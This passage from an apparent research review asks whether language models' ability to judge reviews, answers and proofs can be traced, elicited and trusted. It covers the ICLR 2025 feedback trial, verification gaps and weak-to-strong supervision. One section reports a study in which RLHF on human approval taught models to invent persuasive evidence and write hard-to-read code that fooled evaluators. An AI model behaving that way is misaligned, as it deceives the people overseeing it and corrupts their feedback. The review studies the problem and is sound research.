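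Another of their experiments separates the effect of the labels from that of the rest of the training. A model that learned only from 5,000 labelled summary pairs scored 56.5%. A model that first practised generating pairs of answers to 100,000 prompts, with no indication of which was better, scored 71.6% after training on the same 5,000 labels. Even when the researchers left summaries out of the practice data, it scored 67.4%. The gain can't have come from extra verdicts, because the practice data had none. The model may have learned something new about answers, or the practice may have made its existing knowledge easier to use. Either way, learning to predict answers rather than reviews made it a better judge, which is easier to explain if judging depends on general competence.

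Transfer to new tasks provides a second kind of evidence. If training only brings out a general ability, a judge should also improve on tasks unlike those it trained on, as DeepSeek-GRM did. Removing all the maths data from its training lowered its accuracy on difficult chat pairs from 78.3% to 70.4%, but its accuracy on reasoning only from 83.8% to 82.5%. Maths pairs can't teach a judge much about chat directly, so they must have strengthened something more general, perhaps the habit of checking claims before giving a verdict.

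How much transfers also depends on the design of the judge. Wang and colleagues trained two judges from the same Llama model on the same labels. One used an added layer to give each answer a score, as an ordinary reward model does, and the other read both answers and predicted the letter of the better one. The scoring judge did better on new pairs from their training collection, at 69.3% against 66.8%, but worse on RewardBench, at 74.1% against 80.0%. The researchers think a model can overfit its training data more easily when it only has to turn an answer into a number. Predicting a letter is also closer to what the model did in pre-training, which may help it use what it learned there.

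Auto-J's results are harder to reconcile with this view. Its advantage largely disappeared outside its own test, so training may have taught it a particular set of standards rather than brought out a general ability. Imitation can also teach a model something new. GPT-4's critiques for CritiqueLLM drew on references that people had corrected, and a model trained on those critiques might learn facts or kinds of objection that it had never encountered.

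Reinforcement learning can add less, because it can only strengthen a correct judgment after the model has produced one. But over many rounds it can make a rare way of reasoning common enough to build on, and the model may then reach judgments it would almost never have produced at the start. That would count as creating an ability by Li and Liu's definition.

A more direct test would compare the trained judge with repeated samples from the untrained one, but no one seems to have published one. Liu and colleagues found that voting over eight samples raised the accuracy of a baseline they call "LLM-as-a-Judge" from 67.0% to 67.6%. But that baseline had the same two stages of training as DeepSeek-GRM, so the result doesn't show how much sampling would help an untrained model.

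The test also needs to use a more informative measure, such as a majority vote, than the usual one in maths, which is how often a model finds the right answer at least once in many attempts. With only two possible verdicts, eight coin flips would include the right one 99.6% of the time. A majority vote over 33 independent attempts is right about 88% of the time if the untrained model picks the better answer to a given question 60% of the time, but only about 12% of the time if it picks the better answer 40% of the time.

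Training that turns a 60% chance of a correct verdict into a reliable one therefore does much the same as voting, and can fairly be described as bringing out an ability the model already had. Cases where the untrained model is wrong nearly every time are more revealing, because voting makes the result worse. DeepSeek-V2.5 had such items, which is why the researchers gave it hints, but they don't report whether their finished judge got similar ones right. If a trained judge did, and its critiques identified the actual fault, this would be good evidence that training had added something new. If it mostly improved on pairs that the untrained model already got right more often than not, the better explanation would be that training had brought out an existing ability.

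## How well do models judge reviews and comments?

How well models judge reviews and comments can't confirm or refute the conjecture that they learned to judge from such texts. A peer review mainly shows a model how someone assessed a paper. Text that assesses the review itself, such as an author's reply to a reviewer, is probably much rarer, so a model could have learned to judge papers from reviews and still judge reviews poorly. Judging a review also takes knowledge of its subject, which a model could have learned from other texts, so good results could partly reflect that knowledge.

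### The trial at ICLR 2025

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, used a model to give reviewers feedback on their reviews for its 2025 meeting. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran this as a randomised trial, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and selected none of the reviews in the first group for feedback, half in the second and all in the third. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews and left 22,364 as controls.

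About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system read it along with the paper but not the reviewer's scores. It looked for vague or unjustified criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Under its instructions, a criticism was specific enough if it named the place in the paper, stated the problem, explained why it mattered, and gave examples of what was wrong and what would help. Review B's remark that the experiments "could be stronger" fails this standard, while Review A's request for five runs of each system should pass.

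The system made five calls to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two drafted comments independently, a third merged them, a fourth corrected them and removed petty ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that, for example, only praised the reviewer. The system found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the selected reviews, and its feedback on another 829 failed the tests. The remaining 18,946 reviews received feedback. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see it, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

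Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because it leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but received none. Counting all of those as unrevised still gives a revision rate of 22.4% for the selected reviews, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had chosen only reviews that received three or four comments and where the reviewer had followed more than 60% of them, so the result applies to reviewers who took most of the advice. Reviews revised after feedback also grew by 80 words on average, and the paper cites earlier experiments in which a review's length biased people's opinion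 of it.

The trial did not noticeably change which papers the conference accepted. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But authors wrote 6% longer replies to the selected reviewers.

### Whether the feedback was right

Reviewers may have revised their reviews because the feedback was right, or because any message from the organisers would have prompted them to take another look. The control group received no message, so the trial can't show how much a general reminder to be specific would have achieved. It also didn't measure how often the model's objections were justified. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers followed 12,222 of the 69,836 feedback comments, fewer than one in five. They used Claude to identify these, and its labels matched their own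 on 92% of a sample of 222.

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the conference's reviewers about the feedback. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its relevance at 4.51, slightly but significantly above the neutral 4, and its constructiveness at 3.88. Some complained that it addressed only how they had expressed themselves. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews. The sample is probably not typical, because 57% of these reviewers said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial.

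The system rarely told reviewers that they had misread a paper, because it had to be certain and quote the passage that proved it. In one useful case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Meta's Llama. The system pointed to the paper's results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Most of the feedback asked for more detail, so the trial mainly tested whether a model can recognise vagueness, which it can often do from the review alone.

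### Finding faulty sentences

Two years ago, models were poor at finding faults in reviews when this required close comparison with the paper. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, had experts read 380 human-written reviews of 100 papers on language processing, along with the papers and the authors' replies. The experts marked every review sentence that misread the paper, criticised it without evidence, offered nothing constructive or was offensive. They marked 713 of 11,376 sentences, or 6.3%.

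The researchers then asked six models to find these sentences, using two different prompts. Claude Opus did best when they counted every sentence it flagged under either prompt. It found 42% of the faulty sentences, but only 17% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. In reviews with 1,000 sentences, 63 of them faulty, it would flag about 26 sentences correctly and 130 wrongly. Random flagging would be right about 6% of the time, so the model had some ability. But an editor who relied on it would waste a lot of time.

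The leading models had particular trouble with inaccurate summaries, contradictions and claims about things the authors never wrote. They also missed many superficial comments. Current models may do much better, and a different design may also help. *TADDLE* (2026), for example, describes a system that must support each flaw it reports with evidence from a tool, such as a check against the full text of the paper. ICLR's system limited the harm from false alarms in another way, by telling the model to flag only clear failures and letting reviewers ignore the result.

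### Rating how useful a review is

A judge can rate how much a review would help the authors, instead of looking for faults. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that Sadallah and others fine-tuned for this in 2025. The model rates from 1 to 5 whether the authors could act on a comment and whether the comment refers to a specific part of the paper. It agreed moderately with people, with a weighted kappa of 0.51 for the first rating and 0.53 for the second. The weighting counts a disagreement of two points four times as much as a disagreement of one.

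*Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) found higher agreement for comments on computer code. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and two people judged the same 100 comments, and the people settled their differences by discussion. Kappa was 1 for civility, 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity. A comment can have all these qualities and still be wrong about the code.

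Another problem is that averaging the ratings of single comments can rank a shorter review above a better one, even if the judge rates every comment correctly. In *PRISM* (2026), a judge splits a review into its smallest independent comments and rates each on five aspects, including how specific, well justified and polite it is. A comment's ratings add up to at most 10, and their sum is divided by 10 to give a score between 0 and 1. The review's score is the average over its comments. Suppose a review contains one comment with a score of 0.9. If the reviewer adds a minor but useful correction with a score of 0.5, the average falls to 0.7, even though the review now gives the paper's authors more to work with.

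### The same review in other words

*Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi et al., 2026) tested whether a review's score changes when only its wording does. The study used 674 human-written reviews and 4,044 versions of them reworded by language models. People checked 50 pairs, and in 94% of their answers they judged that the two versions would give an author essentially the same feedback.

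OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored the reviews on 29 measures from four earlier projects, ReviewEval, REMOR, RottenReviews and ScholarPeer. All 29 are supposed to measure content rather than style, yet rewording significantly changed the average score on 23. The table gives examples. The standard deviation measures how much the change varied from case to case.

| Measure | Scale | Average change | Standard deviation |
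|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.38 | 0.31 |
| Actionability (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.29 | 0.31 |
| Overall depth (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.06 | 0.15 |
| Analytical depth (ScholarPeer) | 1–10 | −1.19 | 0.78 |
| Number of insights (ReviewEval) | No upper limit | −0.36 | 4.58 |

Part of the increase in actionability may be justified, because authors can act more easily on a clearer comment. That explanation works less well for comprehensiveness, since the reworded reviews made the same points. Switching the judge to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly helped, as it led to the same conclusion about 24 of the 29 measures.

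Six measures, including the number of insights, passed the researchers' robustness test. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that judges are more stable when they look for concrete content than when they give a broad impression. But the test allows an average change of up to a fifth of the standard deviation, so measures that vary a lot pass more easily. The average number of insights hardly changed, yet the count for a single review often rose or fell by several. Such a measure may be fair for comparing thousands of reviews but unreliable for judging a single one.

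### Machine-written reviews

Language models did the rewording, so the higher scores suggest that judges often favour machine-written prose even when a person supplied the content. The reworded reviews scored lower on ScholarPeer's measures, which compare each review with a human-written one. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that rewording made the reviews look less like that reference.

Whether judges also prefer reviews that a model wrote from scratch depends on what they reward. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) scores a review by how much information it shares with another review of the same paper. Human reviewers scored highest once the researchers discounted strengths and weaknesses that the reviewed paper's authors had already stated. The suggested reason is that people often leave such points out to save effort. Du and colleagues found that 53% of the sentences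 about strengths in model-written reviews merely rephrased the paper. A judge that rewards coverage may therefore favour a model-written review for repeating what the paper's authors already know.

A preference for machine-written text is sometimes justified. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) studied notes that add context to posts on the social network X. People on the political left, right and centre all rated model-written notes as more helpful than human-written ones.

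Participants in conference trials for 2026 also had favourable opinions of model-written reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) collected 5,834 survey responses at AAAI-26, another AI conference. Respondents favoured the model's reviews over human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants in trials at the conferences STOC and ICML found a Google system's feedback on their papers helpful.

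These trials tested how well models write reviews, which requires judging a paper. Rating a review requires judging someone else's criticism of the paper, and a model could write reviews well but rate them badly. For example, it might write a helpful review by raising many standard concerns, but fail to notice that a human reviewer has misread a table.

A model that writes helpful comments can still misjudge a paper overall. The models that Du and colleagues tested as reviewers gave accepted papers an average score of 7.43 out of 10 and rejected papers 7.47. Human reviewers gave the same two groups 6.41 and 4.81. More recent models do better. In *Review Arcade* (2026), one Qwen model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.281, slightly more than human reviewers' scores correlated with one another. But the best model's average error was 0.65, hardly better than the 0.68 from guessing the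 same score for every paper.

### Why votes are a flawed measure

Readers' votes on online comments offer an easy way to check a model's judgments. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) compared upvotes on mental-health comments on Reddit with a language model's ratings of their quality. Comments with more upvotes generally had higher ratings. But if Reddit had ranked comments by the model's ratings, the rated quality of the top comment would have been up to 39% higher. This doesn't prove that readers chose badly, because the researchers used the model's ratings both to rank the comments and to measure the improvement.

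Readers also can't vote on comments they don't see. Suppose 2,000 people see an early comment and 3% of them upvote it, while 200 people see a later one and 15% upvote it. The early comment gets 60 votes and the later one gets 30, although readers of the later comment were five times as likely to upvote it. If the site then moves the early comment to the top, more people see it and the gap in votes grows.

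Existing votes influence readers too. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added votes at random to posts and comments on social media. A downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37.4% on average, while an upvote raised a post's final score by 11.02%. An upvote had no such effect on comments. Because the votes were random, differences in quality can't explain these results.

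"Helpful" votes on product reviews have similar problems. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) cites studies of how the order of reviews and the votes they already have affect later votes. A judge that disagrees with the votes may therefore be right. Systematic effects like these can also mislead models trained on votes, such as WorldPM, because they don't average out over millions of pairs as luck largely should. If people who answer early also tend to write short answers, for example, a model may learn that short answers are better.

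Asking people to rate individual comments avoids some of these problems. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) used classifiers trained on such ratings. Between 3 and 10 people had judged whether each comment was constructive, and its label was the share who said yes. Ranking comments by their scores for constructiveness and curiosity made readers see the discussion as more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. This is better evidence than the result from Reddit, because the classifiers that ranked the comments didn't also judge the outcome.

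Even careful raters can't check everything that matters about a product review. A detailed account of a phone's battery life helps a buyer only if the writer has used the phone. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), neither people nor language models could reliably distinguish real product reviews from ones a model had made up.

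## Why does the question become pressing when models surpass people?

With enough time, a careful reader can usually work out which of two reviews is better. Huang and colleagues are concerned with models whose work is too difficult for that. Their case for tracing where a judge's ability comes from depends on roughly these premises:

1. Developers use human judgments to train models and to test whether they are aligned.
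2. These judgments become unreliable when a model's work goes beyond what people can assess.
3. Some other evaluator must then replace people or help them.
4. Language models are the best candidates.
5. If nobody understands where a judge's ability comes from, nobody can trust its verdicts on cases unlike those in its tests.

All of these premises except the last appear in their paper. They say they want to trace where the ability comes from so that it can be brought out fully, but that doesn't explain why good test results wouldn't be enough. The argument therefore also needs something like the last premise.

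They trace the problem with human judgments to two assumptions behind training. Fine-tuning treats every word of an example answer as correct, and reinforcement learning assumes that the reward model learned from perfect preferences. Neither assumption holds once experts can't find the flaws in an answer or tell which of two is better. Huang and colleagues call the resulting labels noisy. As with forum votes, random mistakes would do little harm, but if a certain kind of wrong answer usually wins, more labels only reinforce the reward model's mistaken preference for it.

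### What knowing the root would make possible

If developers knew where a judge's ability came from, they could better predict where it would fail. A judge that had learned to criticise experiments mainly from peer reviews would probably struggle with a kind of experiment that no reviewer had discussed. A judge that relied on general reasoning would be more likely to fail on problems it couldn't solve itself.

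Knowing where the ability comes from could also help developers choose how to elicit it. If a base model learned how to judge text from reading forum replies, a prompt laid out like a forum thread might work better than a list of criteria. If the ability comes from reasoning, letting the model reason for longer would make more sense.

Errors that a model inherits from people are especially hard to notice, because tests against human labels count them as correct. For example, if critics overrate confident writing, a model that learned from their reviews may overrate it too. Developers who knew which documents had shaped the model's judgment could check them for such habits, but this remains hypothetical until someone traces the judgment to those documents.

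### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is trained to win human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers used two models, each with 7 billion parameters. One read passages of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each passage, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers could check both models' work because readers without a time limit had already determined the correct answers to the questions, and each coding problem had an average of 34 tests.

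They then trained the models with rewards that imitated human approval. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For the programs, they gave a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

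Thirty-five readers and ten students with programming experience judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program. The last two columns of the table give percentages before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
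|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. With the first reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They were still careful, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore probably came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

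After training on approval, the first model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The second model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the models' mistakes with a probe on their hidden states, but it did little better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe to detect deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly.

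Neither model was superhuman, and both are small by current standards. People with more time could have found the errors, so the experiment shows that human judgment can fail well before a model's work exceeds human competence. With a superhuman model, more time would no longer solve the problem. Wen and colleagues also asked only whether each answer was correct, and they note that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

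### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Experts now struggle to check some of the work that models produce in research mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 it published, and special cases of another 27%.

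About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November. In August, OpenAI's staff helped formalise a much smaller set of proofs, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. For the October manuscripts, the company instead warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

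OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14. These numbers are a poor guide to how many errors remain, because independent experts have not checked most of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

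Even finding out what to check takes work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". Without a formal proof, an expert would have to check that verdict, which is the difficulty Huang and colleagues had in mind.

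Mathematicians can still judge such work, but they can't keep up with it. OpenAI later claimed a result in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the main limit on human judgment here is the time that checking takes. There is less evidence that experts with unlimited time would fail. But training a model can require many thousands of judgments, so a lack of time is enough to cause the problem Huang and colleagues describe.

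### Is judging easier than producing?

A model could help with this if checking an answer is easier than finding one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let f be the model that writes the answers and g the judge. J(f) is the average quality of f's answers, which is simply the share that are correct if a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The judge scores each answer y to a prompt x, and a rule w turns the score u into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". This produces a new distribution of answers f′:

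f′(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(u_g(x, y)),

gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the judge keeps 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the judge keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are correct. The gap measures how much the judging improves the answers, which here is 24 points. It is smaller than the difference between the judge's accuracy and the model's. The judge is right about 74% of the answers, because it keeps 32 correct ones and rejects 42 wrong ones, so that difference is 34 points.

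A writer that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the greatest possible gain. In the example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

They measured the gap in base models so that post-training couldn't affect the results, and included four examples in each prompt. On maths problems, the medium-sized and large models improved their answers by judging them, if they reasoned before giving a verdict. The smallest models mostly gained nothing. The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen2 models on two other tasks, trivia questions and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

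| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

Judging hardly helped with trivia. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On Sudoku, judging almost tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the smaller ones, even though a finished puzzle is much easier to check than to solve. So a task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to judge.

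Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could check maths but not Sudoku because they had probably seen people check maths in their training data. This explanation is close to Huang and colleagues' conjecture, but Song and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and didn't examine the training data. They also think checking a Sudoku takes some reasoning and planning, which the smaller models may have lacked.

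In another experiment, Song and colleagues paired writers and judges of different sizes. Stronger judges improved a given writer's answers more, but a given judge helped stronger writers less, because their mistakes are harder to detect. A judge weaker than the writer sometimes didn't help at all. If this pattern continues, a judge that works well on today's answers will be less useful on a superhuman model's.

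When a model judges its own answers, its judgement improves as its writing does. With suitable prompts, the relative gap in quality between the answers a model approved and all its answers grew with the computing power used in pre-training. But when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on the answers it had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the model couldn't recognise correct answers that it rarely gave.

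### Do the best writers make the best judges?

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared how models rank as writers with how they rank as judges. They had 15 models answer two sets of instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one by GPT-4. They ranked the models as writers by the share of these comparisons each model won. The models then judged such pairs themselves, and the researchers ranked them as judges by their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by kappa.

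The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.971 for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical instructions, and 0.839 for AlpacaEval, a set of 805 more open-ended ones. These figures exclude the pairs on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed, which made up more than half of each set. With those pairs included, the correlations fell to 0.793 and 0.743. They were also generally lower when a weaker model replaced GPT-4o.

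Liu and colleagues used this result to build AlignEval, a test that ranks models by how well they judge 2,671 fixed pairs of answers, so nobody has to grade new answers. For 23 models, its rankings correlated at 0.856 with those of Chatbot Arena users when GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, and at 0.885 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Combining AlignEval with IFEval, which automatically checks whether a model follows exact instructions, raised both correlations to 0.946. But IFEval alone reached 0.919, so AlignEval added little.

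The rankings also depended on which model supplied the reference verdicts. An earlier version of GPT-4o came second when GPT-4o supplied them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Liu and colleagues interpret this as self-preference.

The correlation suggests that writing and judging improve together, as one would expect if judging depends on general competence. It doesn't show that judging is easier than writing, because all 15 models could be poor judges even if the better writers judge better than the rest. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models wrote better than they judged, or rejected their own answers to maths problems.

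If so, the best writer would probably also be the best available judge, which would help with assessing superhuman models. But this method can't show whether the pattern holds for models more capable than GPT-4o, which supplies the reference verdicts. When GPT-4o is wrong, a better judge loses marks for disagreeing with it.

### What machines can check

One objection to the whole argument is that proofs and programs don't need a judge, because a machine can check them. The best example so far is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released in November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that it has 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. No one could review that much code by hand, and no one needed to understand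 how Claude had helped find the proof.

Formal checking still leaves some judgments to people. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but someone has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's formalised results. The comparison is usually much shorter than the proof, but it matters. For an earlier OpenAI proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different proof.

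Testing a program gives a weaker guarantee than a formal proof, because a wrong program can pass every test that someone thought to write. Much other work, such as medical advice, policy proposals and peer reviews, has no formal statement to check. Machine checking therefore removes the need for a judge only in parts of mathematics and programming.

### Trusting a judge without understanding it

Where a judge's ability comes from matters even if its verdicts have been right so far. Thousands of correct verdicts on varied texts are a good reason to trust a judge on similar texts. But people can only confirm verdicts on work they are able to assess, and a judge's accuracy can change when the writer does, so earlier results can be a poor guide to later ones. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the evaluators' error rate rose by up to 15.6 points after the model had trained to win approval. Song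 and colleagues found that the same judge helped less with stronger writers.

The last premise of the argument is too strong. Developers need some reason to expect that a judge's accuracy will carry over to harder work, but they don't have to know where the ability came from. Song and colleagues found that stronger writers are harder to judge, and they did so without knowing how their judges had learned to judge. Developers could measure such trends directly, or use tests designed for work that people can't grade. Knowing the source would give them one more reason to trust or distrust a judge on harder work.

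### Whether human standards set a limit

If models learned to judge text from human comments, they might be unable to judge it better than the people who wrote those comments. Finding the source of the ability and eliciting it fully would then produce a model that judges only as well as a very good human critic, which might not be enough for work beyond human ability.

But a judge can apply a human standard to work that no human could assess. People created the rules of proof, yet computers can apply them to 17 million lines of code. Review A's objection also uses a human standard, that a gain should be larger than the variation between runs. A capable judge could apply it to an experiment too complicated for any reviewer to follow. The limit would then be the judge's ability to understand the experiment, which could keep growing as models improve.

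The objection is more convincing when the standard is human approval, as with a persuasive essay or good advice. A judge that learned from readers' quick reactions may share the weaknesses that made Wen and colleagues' evaluators accept wrong answers. Better reasoning might not correct this, because the judge might only get better at predicting what convinces a hurried reader. Methods that avoid human labels might help, but they can't remove weaknesses the model has already learned from human text unless something in the training counteracts them.

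## Can the ability be brought out without reliable human labels?

If people can't tell which of two answers is better, developers don't have correct labels for training a model to judge. They could train it on flawed labels and hope it becomes more accurate than the labels. Or they could use no labels and search for a set of verdicts that is coherent according to the model. Both approaches assume that the model can already judge well and that they only have to bring out this ability.

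### Learning from a weaker judge

Nobody can yet try this on superhuman models, so researchers study a smaller version of the problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model stand in for the human supervisor. They used base models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest had up to ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest. The experiment has three steps:

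1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. These are the weak labels.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − small model) / (ceiling − small model).

Suppose the small model picks the better answer in 60% of pairs and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% recovers half of the gap, and one that reaches 62% recovers a tenth. A student that copies the small model exactly, including its mistakes, stays at 60% and recovers none of the gap.

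In almost every setting, the students did better than the models that labelled their data. On 22 language tasks, including tests of common sense and sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. In reward modelling, where students predicted which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues conclude that today's training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models. They leave open why the students did so much worse at reward modelling than on the language tasks.

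Part of the problem is that students learn their supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy in reward modelling rose and then fell within the first pass through the weak labels. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. On the language tasks, the researchers rewarded students for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

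In reward modelling, first training the base models to predict the text of both good and bad answers, without showing them which ones people preferred, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. The gain held even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. GRAM, described in the section on training, also became a better judge after training on answers without preference labels. But some of the answers in the OpenAI data may have come from people or stronger models, so the students may have learned from them what a good answer looks like.

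The experiment differs from the real problem in two ways that probably make its results too optimistic. First, a language model has read a great deal of human text, so it may be much better at predicting human mistakes than these students were at predicting a small model's. It could then learn to give the answer a human rater would give instead of the one it has worked out. Second, the pre-training text contains many examples of people doing the experiment's tasks well. If models learned to judge from human reviews, as Huang and colleagues conjecture, the text contains examples of human-level judgment too. Superhuman judgment may be harder to bring out because the text has no examples of it.

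### Do the gains carry over to other preferences?

Burns and colleagues mostly tested students on examples like those they had trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained weak-to-strong reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others of the same general kind. For example, their three harmlessness datasets differ in prompts, raters and style of answer. The supervisors had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion.

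Good results on the dataset a student trained on often didn't carry over to other datasets. One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on new pairs from that data, but by only 0.52 points on another dataset, RAIL. Another student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on the data it trained on, yet did 0.39 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's data. A PGR that high means the student's gain was about 15 times the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the gap was tiny and the percentage is not very informative.

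Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces generally useful representations in the student with ones that suit a single dataset. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before the training. It adds a penalty for moving away from that copy:

loss = preference loss + λ × distance,

where the distance is the average squared difference between the hidden states of the student and the copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ANCHOR was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons of accuracy gains. With a student trained on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences about helpfulness, it raised the gain on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 still did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data. If staying close to the pre-trained model generally helps, that model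 probably already represents much of what matters for judging, though the penalty might also work simply by preventing overfitting.

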